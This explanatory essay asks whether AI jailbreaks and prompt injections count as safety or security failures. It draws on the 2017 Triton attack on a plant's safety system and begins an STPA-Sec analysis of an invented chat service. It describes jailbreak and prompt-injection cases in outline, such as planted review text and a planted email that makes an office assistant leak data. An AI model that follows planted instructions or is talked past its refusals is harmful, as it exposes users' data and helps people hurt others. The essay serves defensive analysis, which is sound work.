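# When a jailbreak is a safety failure, when it is a security failure, and why the difference matters

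## What safety, security and jailbreak mean, and why the definitions disagree

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that it does something its developer built it to refuse. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. Developers then train them further to decline some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime or a weapon. A jailbreak usually works through the wording of the request alone, and needs no access to the developer's computers.

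People commonly class a jailbreak as a safety failure or a security failure. In a safety failure, a product does harm, as when a heater catches fire. In a security failure, an adversary beats a defence, as when a burglar opens a lock. Companies, courts and governments have used both classifications, partly because neither "safety" nor "security" has a settled meaning, a problem that predates AI.

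### Safety and security in engineering

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. A safe product can therefore still carry some risk, and society's current values determine how much is tolerable. Electropedia's *safety* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, specifies that the unacceptable risk is "to the outside" from the equipment in question.

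Neither wording mentions intention, but safety engineers have mostly used "safety" in a narrow sense, to mean freedom from harm that nobody intended. Their discipline traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, as Paul noted in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* (2015), until events such as the September 11 attacks and the Stuxnet malware forced a rethink. A broader sense, which developed in the US defence industry after the Second World War, covers every loss, whatever its cause. An explosion at a chemical plant is a safety failure in both senses if a valve stuck, but only in the broad sense if an intruder shut the valve.

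Security means protecting a system, and what depends on it, against deliberate attacks. Information security specialists usually divide it into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the system or its data without authorization) and availability (the system works when its users need it). A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system break its rules.

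Definitions of safety and security vary by industry. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) compared the definitions used in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Many languages also use a single word for both ideas. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the Chinese *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* as examples, and warn that governments negotiating over "AI safety" may disagree about what the phrase covers without noticing.

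AI developers have not settled on shared definitions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes "safety" and "security" as inconsistently defined and adds its own definition, under which AI safety includes behaving ethically, fairly and transparently. This differs greatly from the engineers' definitions, which refer to injury and damage.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and safeguards

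Suppose a film website runs an AI assistant that must never give away an ending. Any measure the company takes to enforce this is a safeguard. The company might train the assistant to decline when a visitor asks who the murderer is (refusal training), or it might monitor conversations and suspend visitors who repeatedly try to get endings. Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as harmful. Here, it could block any reply that names the murderer. Developers now commonly combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

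A visitor who gets the ending by asking for the plot as a bedtime story has jailbroken the assistant. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it more strictly, as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". The words "attack" and "intended" cause difficulties discussed below.

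Prompt injection involves a third party. For example, someone posts a film review containing an instruction for AI systems to recommend a particular film. When another visitor asks an assistant to summarise the reviews, it follows the planted instruction and recommends the film. The visitor has broken no rule and doesn't know anything went wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, a jailbreak tries to subvert the safety filters inside the model, whereas a prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions. NIST's catalogue uses "indirect prompt injection" for the planted kind and "prompt injection" for a wider category.

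### Three tests for classing a failure

Most arguments over whether an incident belongs to safety or security rely on one of three tests, often without naming it. Under the intent test, a failure belongs to security if someone set out to make the system misbehave, and to safety otherwise. The harm test depends on who suffers. Damage to the system or its owner points to security, and damage to other people points to safety. The mechanism test depends on what failed. If an access control failed, meaning a software rule that determines which people or programs can reach something, the failure belongs to security, and security engineers repair the rule. If the failure was in learned behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse, it belongs to safety. Developers then have no such rule to repair and can only retrain the behaviour and measure how often it still goes wrong.

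Applied to three simple cases, the tests give different answers.

| Case | Intent test | Harm test | Mechanism test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions | Security | Safety | Safety |
| A planted email makes an office assistant leak data | Security | Security, mostly | Both |
| A distressed user rephrases a request until the model complies | Unclear | Safety | Safety |

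A user who wants dangerous instructions is an adversary by any standard. Yet the developer loses little directly, since its secrets are intact and its service still runs. The people at risk are strangers whom the user may go on to hurt. The mechanism that failed was refusal training. If a classifier also let the answer through, the mechanism test becomes less clear, because a classifier works like an access control but is usually a trained model that makes mistakes at some rate.

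The tests come closest to agreeing on the planted email. An outsider attacked, and the organisation that runs the assistant lost confidential data. If the data belonged to its customers, some of the harm also fell outside the organisation. The model made a learned error by treating an incoming email as a command. But somebody had also given the assistant access to confidential files and a way to send text outside the organisation, and removing either permission would have stopped the leak even if the model still obeyed the email.

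A distressed user is the hard case to classify. This person asks for information that could hurt them, is refused, and rephrases the request until the system answers. Because they meant to get past the refusal, NIST's definition of a jailbreak arguably fits, even though they did not mean to attack anyone and may have thought they were only explaining themselves better. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area here, but their examples are people who provoke a system out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Product safety guidance fits the case better. ISO/IEC's guide tells designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. It also singles out vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of their mental condition. By that standard,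 the designer should have expected the rephrasing, and the failure is one of safety. The developer's logs, however, might look much the same as in the case of the dangerous instructions, with a refusal, several new attempts, and then an answer.

### The case for dividing by intent

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that intent should decide whether a failure is one of safety or security. They define AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. They object to looser usage, such as in the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which counted malicious use of AI as a safety risk.

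Their best argument is an analogy from communications engineering. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may corrupt it. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch reveals the error. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message deliberately and can compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Bob receives the wrong message in both cases, but an engineer who mistakes one threat for the other will build the wrong defence.

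The scheme is less clear about misuse. Lin and colleagues split misuse by intent. They count a user relying on false medical advice that a chatbot gave because of gaps in its training data as misuse in a safety context, and an attacker forcing a chatbot past its safety filters to produce malicious code as misuse in a security context. They call the attacker's technique prompt injection, though Willison would call it jailbreaking. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they place misuse "at the intersection" of the two fields. Their summary of chatbot risks also lists defending against jailbreaks under security and avoiding harmful instructions under safety, so a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions is both a security failure and a safety failure.

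One cause of this is the word "unintended", since the definition does not specify whose intention counts. The user who obtained the dangerous instructions intended the result, but the developer did not. From the developer's side, the outcome is an unintended harm and so a safety failure, even with an adversary present. The analogy also fits jailbreaks poorly. Eve is an intruder on the line, and a secret key keeps her out. A jailbreaker is often a paying customer typing into the box provided, and no key can separate that customer from an honest one. The two differ in their purpose, which a developer can usually only guess from the text.

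The security definition is also hard to apply to a jailbreak that yields dangerous instructions. Such a jailbreak exposes no secret and stops no service, so it counts as a security failure only if it breaches integrity. Qi and colleagues class it that way, as damage to the integrity of the guardrail, their word for a safeguard built into or around a model. AISI Japan's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* also includes "safeguard bypass" in a diagram organised around confidentiality, integrity and availability. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues instead list "misuse violations" as a class of attack separate from violations of availability, integrity and privacy. They have no such class for older AI that only makes predictions. They seem to accept that the three properties, which specialists devised to protect information, do not fully suit a system that can be used against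 outsiders while still working properly for its owner.

### The case for managing both together

Qi and colleagues are less concerned with where to draw the line between safety and security. They distinguish the two by what needs protecting. Safety means keeping the system from harming its surroundings, while security means keeping malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. They argue that anyone managing AI risk should pursue both aims and state both explicitly, whatever they call them.

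Qi and colleagues apply this to a dispute about whether jailbreaks matter. They argue that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a security failure even if the model's answer is worthless. Critics had pointed out that a jailbroken model's answer about building a bomb was naive and impractical, and so no real hazard. For Qi and colleagues, attack and defence around the guardrail form "a self-contained security game", worth studying while the stakes are low because more capable models will raise them. They add that safety and security work depend on each other. Refusal training, a safety measure, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but security work is needed to stop a determined adversary from getting past the refusal.

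The evidence for naming both safety and security as aims comes mainly from how institutions have treated them. The US National Science Foundation ran a funding programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries; the military research agency DARPA had a separate programme for that work. Medical devices are a stronger example. Federal rules already required their makers to manage safety risks, yet the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress legislated on the point in 2022. Qi and colleagues also cite a 2023 technical report on a language model that uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, but this is much weaker evidence because a word count shows little about what the developers tested.

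They also say, with caveats, that under US law a company that released a model without guardrails might be liable for the harm that followed. If the company had followed best practice and users broke through its guardrails, the break-in might cut the causal link between the company and the harm, in which case calling the event a security failure would help the company's defense.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on older industries. In aviation, one group maintains the aircraft and another screens passengers and reinforces cockpit doors, so managing both safety and security means funding two separate jobs. In a chatbot, the same trained refusal has to protect a distressed user and resist a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues admit that these aims can conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks, can improve its worst-case performance while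 lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They advise understanding the tension, which leaves open who should decide when it arises. The idea of a self-contained game also has a drawback. If any broken guardrail is a failure in itself, the film ending and the weapon recipe count equally, and somebody still has to consider harm to decide which to fix first.

Part of the paper is also out of date. Qi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that jailbreaks easily circumvented existing training. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested the flagship models of leading companies, drawing on a taxonomy of more than 60 common jailbreaks, and found safeguards still imperfect but much more robust than those of earlier models. The case for pursuing both safety and security still holds, but the legal point may need revising. Qi and colleagues observed that a company could plead the absence of any settled best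 practice, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard for this kind of robustness.

### Who owns it, how people test for it, and whom they tell

No available definition makes all three tests agree. The practical questions that remain in any particular case are who is responsible for handling the problem, how people test for it, and whom they tell.

Ownership determines which team receives a report, whose budget pays for the repair and who answers for any harm. Safety work tends to draw on people who study how products affect society, while security work tends to draw on people trained to think like attackers. A jailbreak report can go to either group, or be handled by neither if each thinks the other is responsible.

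Safety and security testing differ in how they use probability. A safety engineer estimates how often something goes wrong in ordinary use. That estimate can mislead badly when there is an attacker. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls the route to it. The book chapter *The Notion of Security Risk* goes further and argues that probability does not belong in the concept of security risk. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks, possibly because they had come to refuse anything that resembled one. A model can evidently do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and Maple and colleagues treat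 the two as separate properties.

Safety and security instincts conflict most directly over disclosure. People using a dangerous consumer product need to know about the danger, but researchers who find a software vulnerability customarily practise coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor first and allowing time for a fix before they publish. Qi and colleagues describe a similar split in nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, because the latter could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Jailbreak testers have so far leaned towards the security custom. The *AI Security Leaderboard* went to the companies unredacted before a redacted version was published, and Maple and colleagues withhold their attack prompts from the public. But Maple and colleagues also point out that a benchmark, unlike a report of a single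 defect, makes public comparisons between products, and that nobody can centrally patch a model whose weights are already free to download. Waiting for the vendor to fix such a model may mean waiting for a fix that never reaches the copies already in use.

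## The 2017 Triton attack: a plant's safety system fails and the cause is first read as a fault

In 2017, intruders put malicious software into the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The software, which security companies named Triton or Trisis, shut down part of the plant in June, but a check of the equipment found no sign of an attack. Nobody discovered the intruders until after a second shutdown in August. The case involves no AI, but it raised the questions of who is responsible for a failure, how to test for it and whom to tell. The question of responsibility came up before anyone knew what kind of failure it was.

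### What a safety instrumented system does

A petrochemical plant has a control system that keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. It also has a safety instrumented system, a separate controller that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. For example, if sensors show that the pressure in a vessel has passed a set limit, the safety controller closes the fuel valve without waiting for human approval. E&E News, a US energy news service that reconstructed the Triton case in 2019, compares the equipment to a household circuit breaker.

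The Saudi plant used Triconex controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric. Some of them protected the burners and a unit that recovers sulfur. A failure there could have released hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas that can also burn or explode.

Process safety engineers own these systems because designing one requires knowing how fast the pressure can rise and which valve can close without creating a new danger downstream. They expect stuck valves, worn sensors and design mistakes. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) notes that safety systems usually belong to engineering teams rather than security teams, and describes Triton as the first known attack to reach the engineering side.

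### The June shutdown

On a Saturday evening in June 2017, a Triconex controller tripped and part of the plant went offline. The engineers could not see why, since everything seemed to be working normally. Schneider examined the hardware, the plant restarted, and nothing more happened until August.

The US government later linked the June shutdown to Triton. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the first use of the malware to that month. In an indictment described in Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, prosecutors allege that the intruders entered the company's office network in May, reached a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and installed an early version of Triton on one controller minutes before the shutdown.

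Accounts differ on how Schneider handled the June event. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August investigation, told a conference in January 2019 that the plant had called in Schneider, which pulled the logs, checked the mechanics, studied the data in its laboratory and attributed the failure to a mechanical fault. Schneider replied that its staff had not been on site. It said the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. According to Schneider, cutting the power had erased their memory, so the laboratory could check only whether the controllers still performed their safety function. It found no fault and sent them back. E&E News agrees with Gutmanis that Schneider's specialists ran tests at the plant, but reports that they found nothing very unusual, which is closer to Schneider's version.

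Schneider misdiagnosed the shutdown if Gutmanis is right, but if Schneider's account is correct, it made no diagnosis and the plant restarted with the shutdown unexplained. Restarting without an explanation is arguably worse, because a healthy controller stopping a plant for no visible reason is a sign that something else acted on it. Neither side is neutral, since Schneider had a product to defend and Gutmanis was about to join Dragos, which sells industrial security. Gutmanis also had not been at the plant in June.

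### The August shutdown and the discovery of an intruder

E&E News reports that the second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on Friday, August 4. Dark Reading gives the date as August 7, a Monday, but several investigators describe a weekend evening with few staff on site. This time the malware had reached six controllers. Engineers in the control room again saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor.

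In an episode of the podcast *Darknet Diaries* based partly on interviews with the investigators, Rhysider says the plant's staff found in the logs that someone had sent changes to the controllers at an hour when nobody had approved any. They traced the changes to an engineering computer and found that someone was connected to it remotely without permission.

Even then, some people at the plant described an equipment problem. Gutmanis told Rhysider that the plant asked for a security analyst to join a call about "mechanical issues" and mentioned only the August shutdown. According to Schneider's statement, however, the plant suspected a cyberattack in August and asked for help, and a local engineer responded within four hours. Both accounts could be true if different people at the plant believed different things.

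Gutmanis and a colleague, Naser Aldossary, flew in about two weeks after the shutdown and first suspected an insider. They found files on the engineering computer that did not belong there and copied the machine's contents. They then found in firewall records that someone was connecting from outside the company. By the time they checked the computer again, the intruders had deleted the files, so without the copy the investigators might have had little to study.

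The plant next hired FireEye, a US security company, which published an analysis in December 2017 without naming the victim. E&E News and Hart Energy have since identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea. In its March 2022 press release *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence research institute, but these remain allegations.

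The intruders probably did not want either shutdown. According to the FBI, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly, and the controllers detected it and put the plant into a safe state. The intruders' aim is less certain. Prosecutors allege that the intruders meant to disable the safety system while it appeared to work normally, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Marina Krotofil, who worked on FireEye's investigation, told Rhysider that investigators had not found a component that would do the damage. FireEye considered several possible aims, from an expensive false alarm to a deliberate gas release with the shutdown system disabled.

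Under the intent test, Triton is a security failure whatever the attackers' aim was. But applying the test requires knowing that someone acted deliberately, and in June nobody knew that. The harm test points to a safety failure, since the people most at risk were workers and neighbours.

The result of the mechanism test changed as the investigation went on. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) stated that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products. Schneider then found that it did exploit a previously unknown flaw in the controller, and fixed the flaw in a version released in June 2018. The attack also depended on how the plant's staff used the controllers' physical keys. Nobody could load new software onto a controller unless its key was in the "program" position, and staff had left the keys in that position on the controllers that the intruders reached. Rhysider reports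 that it took about ten minutes to walk out to a controller, and that operators saw a daily alert about the keys and cleared it.

### What the first diagnosis cost

The most direct consequence of the misdiagnosis was that the attackers had two more months to work. Gutmanis said that they ran their programs several times between June and July. According to Dark Reading's description of the indictment, they also stole more passwords and returned with a version of Triton customised for that model of controller. They had compromised one controller in June and six by August. The plant then lost more than a week of production. No account reports an injury, but for those two months people worked in a plant where an intruder could reach the last defence against a gas release.

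An investigation in June might not have found the intruders. If cutting the power did erase the controller's memory, the device held no evidence. But Gutmanis's team later found remote connections from the office network to the engineering computers, and antivirus software had flagged a password-stealing tool. It is unclear from the published accounts how much of this evidence existed in June. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, said the attackers had been in the company's network since 2014, which would mean three years of traces, but the indictment's account begins in May 2017.

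The plant treated the June shutdown as an equipment problem, which left the attackers inside. The opposite mistake, treating a worn part as an attack, would only have wasted some investigators' time. But plants do shut down for ordinary reasons, and a full security investigation every time would be expensive. A less expensive rule would be to call in security staff when the hardware check finds nothing wrong. On Schneider's account, that rule would have applied in June.

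In the laboratory, Schneider tested whether the controllers performed their safety function correctly. That is the right test for a failing component, but it reveals little about whether someone had been changing the software, particularly after the memory was gone.

Information about the attack spread slowly and unevenly. On August 14 a Saudi financial news site reported that a "brief outage" had been solved. Schneider said the plant had told it to communicate only with FireEye. Gutmanis complained that the exchange with Schneider was one-way, and said his team first heard Schneider's findings at a conference. His employer had more than 170 plants and needed to assess those that used Schneider controllers. Its team also shared information with the Saudi government. Dragos found the malware independently in November, told its customers and the US Department of Homeland Security, and waited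 for FireEye to publish first. Gutmanis disclosed new details of the June incident at a conference in January 2019.

Security teams have good reason for this kind of caution, because publicity tells intruders what the defenders know. The FBI says the intruders in this case later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded. But plant workers also had a safety reason to know that the shutdown system might not protect them. Aldossary recalled stepping outside during the investigation and wondering whether it was safe to breathe the air.

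### How engineers grade safety and security

The engineers first read the June shutdown as a fault, which reflects how their profession separates safety from security. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both grade a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant rarely needs, each level corresponds to a range of average probabilities that the function will fail when needed. IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand.

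| Level | Safety integrity level: chance of failing when needed | Security level: what the protection should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
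| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

The two scales share only the numbers 1 to 4. A SIL 3 controller does not necessarily have security level 3, and may have no protection against an attacker.

An engineer can use the safety scale to estimate an accident rate, compare it with a target, and decide whether to buy better equipment. Suppose a vessel becomes dangerously over-pressured once in ten years, and the SIL 3 function that should relieve the pressure fails 5 of every 10,000 times it is needed. The expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005 a year, or one accident in 20,000 years.

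If an attacker also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of disabling the function and over-pressuring the vessel, the total rises to 0.00105 accidents a year, or about one in 950 years. Upgrading to a SIL 4 function that fails ten times less often improves this only to about one in 995 years, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the attacker. The 1 in 1,000 figure for that risk was made up for the example.

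Engineers can estimate how often valves fail from past records. Kriaa (2016) explains in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems* that safety hazards stay fairly stable over time, so past accidents are a reliable guide. The likelihood of an attack, however, depends on who the attacker is, what they can do and how much they want to do it. These factors can change in a week, and publishing a new flaw can change them for every plant at once. The same problem arises when estimating failure rates for AI safeguards.

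An attacker also invalidates the usual calculation of how much backup equipment reduces risk. If two valves each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if two identical controllers share a software flaw, someone who knows the flaw can exploit it in both. Safety engineers do allow for failures with a shared cause, such as a bad batch of parts, but they estimate how common these are from experience. Menon and Vidalis say that diversity and redundancy are among the practices that do not translate well from safety to security.

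Langner (2017) makes a related criticism of safety analysis. Analysts often require that no single component's failure should lead to an unacceptable consequence. Langner thinks this is a good rule but not enough, because an attacker can make several components fail together and choose when they do.

Attacks can still be quantified. Kriaa modelled Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a chain of steps, each with a probability of success or an average duration. For example, the chance of exploiting certain flaws was one in two, and the average time to infect a control computer was 15 days. For one type of controller, the overall probability of success was 0.6. However, Kriaa took the inputs from personal estimates and security consultants' writings, and the result applies only if someone is already carrying out the attack. The model is therefore more useful for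 comparing routes into a plant than for estimating how often an attack will succeed.

Each family of standards partly addresses the other's subject. IEC 61508 calls for a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis identifies a malicious act, and refers engineers to IEC 62443. The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, requires a security risk assessment of the safety system. IEC 62443 includes measures directly relevant to Triton, such as separating the safety system's communications from the rest of the plant's network and restricting what the engineering computer can do. Gutmanis said that the Saudi plant had a secure design "on paper" but a badly configured firewall.

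### Four ways that safety and security requirements interact

*A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compares methods for designing and assessing plants that account for both safety and security risks. The relations it uses to describe how safety and security requirements affect each other have become a common reference, and Kriaa's thesis explains them with examples.

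In conditional dependency, safety cannot hold without security, or security without safety. Kriaa describes an imaginary pipeline carrying a polluting liquid, with control units that compare pressure readings along its length and close the valves if the difference grows too large. The shutdown works only if the readings are genuine, so an attacker who can falsify them can cause a spill. Security can also depend on safety, because after an accident, safety alarms take priority on the operators' screens and may displace intrusion warnings.

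Mutual reinforcement means that a measure taken for safety also improves security, or the reverse. The message authentication code in the example of Alice and Bob also catches accidental errors, so it can replace a plain checksum. The key on a Triconex controller blocks both careless changes and remote attackers, provided someone turns it back after use. In the Triton attack, the controllers' checks for abnormal behaviour caught malware that its makers had not finished debugging. A better-written version might have passed the same checks.

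In antagonism, safety and security requirements conflict. The standard example is the exit door of a restricted building, which safety engineers want unlocked in case of fire and security engineers want locked against intruders. Kriaa also cites a luxury car whose doors unlocked when weight pressed on the roof, so that passengers could get out after a rollover. Thieves learned to unlock the doors by jumping on the roof. Software updates cause a similar conflict in a plant, because they fix security flaws but often require restarting equipment that has to run continuously.

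Safety and security are independent when a measure for one has no effect on the other. For example, adding a second identical controller protects against the breakdown of the first, but may only duplicate its vulnerabilities. Kriaa argues that these cases are worth identifying because people too easily assume that a safety assessment will also cover security.

### One analysis or two

Engineers disagree about whether to analyse safety and security together. In a unified analysis, they use one method to produce one list of requirements. In a coordinated analysis, they use separate methods, then compare the results to find conflicts.

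Supporters of unification mostly argue that it saves money. Kriaa reports that Derock and colleagues compared a safety standard with a security standard, found the two processes very similar, and proposed that one engineer should do both jobs. Novak and colleagues warned that developing the two separately could raise costs, lengthen projects and reduce performance. A single analysis can also rank all the dangers on one scale. *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* presents a method that ranks risks to safety, whether from accident or malice, and uses it to choose between conflicting requirements. Such a ranking still needs probabilities for attacks, which raise the difficulties described above.

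The argument for coordinating safety and security analyses rather than merging them is that a merged method can hide conflicts between the two. Eames and Moffett, whose distinction Kriaa follows, argued that unification gives developers a poorer understanding of the system and makes the analysis of each property less thorough. In the exit door example, if one list requires the door to be unlocked and another requires it to be locked, somebody has to resolve the conflict. A single list may contain only the compromise, with no record of what was given up. Earlier attempts at joint analysis also struggled to reconcile the two fields' approaches and vocabulary, as Howard (2019) notes in *A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety*. Howard's solution extends STPA, a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control. STPA-Sec also extends STPA,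 to cover deliberate attacks.

The argument for coordination seems stronger for a plant, where the two jobs call for different knowledge and the conflicts can kill people. But it depends on the two groups exchanging their results, which civil aviation has found hard to arrange. Kriaa traces the history of DO-326, a standard for protecting aircraft against information security threats. Its first version, in 2010, placed security work inside safety work. A 2013 draft separated them but had each inform the other. The final 2014 revision separated them further, so that safety findings feed into the security assessment but security findings no longer go directly to the safety assessment. Kriaa attributes the changes to the difficulty of putting the ideal process into practice.

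Bhosale (2026) finds that risk management for industrial control systems still treats safety and security as separate processes and relies on slow manual assessments. In the Saudi case, Phil Neray of the industrial security company CyberX blamed a breakdown between the people who ran the office computers and the people who ran the plant's control equipment. No one had clearly defined which team had to make sure the security controls were in place and working. A joint analysis at the design stage could have listed the firewall and the keys as requirements, but someone would still have had to check the firewall's settings and act on the daily alert about the keys.

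## An STPA-Sec analysis of one jailbreak, step by step

STPA-Sec extends STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) to deliberate attacks. It is one way to analyse safety and security together, an approach engineers disagree about. A company that analysed a jailbreak this way could make someone responsible for the problem before deciding whether it was a safety failure or a security failure.

### Accidents as failures of control

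Traditional safety analysis treats an accident as a chain of events in which one part breaks, which makes another part fail, and so on until somebody gets hurt. Engineers developed most of its techniques before 1980, for machines simple enough that broken parts caused most accidents.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents come from inadequate control. A system is safe as long as its controllers keep its behaviour within limits called constraints. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole organisation. Broken parts can cause an accident, but so can parts that all work as designed, if the designers misjudged how they would interact.

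Every controller also needs some model of the thing it controls. For a thermostat, this is just the latest temperature reading. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong. In a friendly fire accident, the missile works and the crew follow their orders, but they have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy one. A sensor may have failed or an enemy may have fed them false data, but they fire at the wrong aircraft in either case.

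Leveson uses "safety" broadly to mean freedom from any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. The people with a stake in the system decide what counts as a loss, which could be a death, a polluted river or a damaged reputation. The definition covers losses whatever their cause, so security is part of safety.

One of Leveson's examples is the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges. The control system sent a command to speed up when the centrifuges were already spinning at their maximum speed. This command broke the constraint that they must never exceed that speed. A mechanical limiter would have enforced the constraint whether the command came from an attacker or a programmer's mistake.

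### Starting from losses instead of threats

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced STPA-Sec to move analysts' attention "away from threats as the proximate cause of losses" and toward the structure that let the system become vulnerable. Security analysts often start with the threats, listing who might attack a system, what the attackers want and how they would get in.

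In 2014 they restated the argument in military terms. Deciding which services must keep working and which losses are unacceptable is strategy, and it should come before the tactics of guarding a network. A list of unacceptable losses is shorter and changes more slowly than a list of threats, which keeps growing. Designers also know far more about their own system than about the people who might attack it, and fixing one weakness can defeat several threats at once. Finally, nobody may ever learn what an attacker intended, and at the Saudi plant in June 2017 nobody knew there was an attacker.

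*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, 2021) compares this approach to strengthening a castle's walls without caring who the enemy is. Yu grants that starting from threats works well against known attacks, because analysts can draw on databases and experience. It works less well for new kinds of system, where analysts have little experience.

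Much jailbreak testing starts from threats, as the *AI Security Leaderboard* did with its list of common jailbreaks. Such a list is good for checking whether known attacks still work, but it is little help in finding out whether anyone at the company would notice a new one, or who would then have to act. The castle comparison, however, makes a chat service look easier to defend than it is. Nobody can inspect a trained model and list all the wordings that will get past it, the way a builder can inspect a wall for thin places. Developers find those wordings mainly by trying them, so they have to think about attackers fairly early.

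### An invented chat service: losses, hazards and controllers

Suppose a company runs a public chat service. A user asks how to make a poison, and the model refuses. The user then disguises the request as a harmless task, and the model answers in full.

The analysis begins with the losses that the company and the public want to avoid. Here there are four:

- someone harms other people with the model's help
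- a user comes to harm
- private data is exposed
- the service refuses legitimate users.

The next step is to list the hazards, meaning states of the system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. A hazard has to be something the designers can control. For an aircraft, the hazard is flying too close to a mountain, and the mountain is part of the surroundings. Similarly, the would-be poisoner is part of the chat service's surroundings, and the hazard is that the service gives out the instructions.

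| Hazard | Losses it can lead to |
|---|---|
| The service gives a user workable instructions for serious harm | Other people harmed; user harmed |
| The service gives a user in crisis information that they could use to hurt themselves | User harmed |
| The service reveals personal data to someone with no right to see it | Private data exposed |
| The service refuses a permitted request | Legitimate user refused; user harmed, if the request was urgent |

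Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, so the first hazard becomes "the service must not give users workable instructions for serious harm". *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also includes second-level constraints, which state what must happen if the system gets into the hazardous state anyway. Here, if the service does give out such instructions, the company must, within a set time, find out and stop it from happening again.

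The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram that shows who can command what and which information comes back. The chat service has four controllers.

| Controller | What it can do | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained model | Answer or decline | The conversation so far |
| Classifier | Let an answer through, block it, or keep a conversation blocked | The request and the model's answer |
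| Account enforcement | Warn or suspend a user | The number of blocked answers on each account |
| Safeguards team | Retrain the model and the classifier, set how readily the classifier blocks, write the rules for suspensions | Logs, test results, complaints and reports from outsiders |

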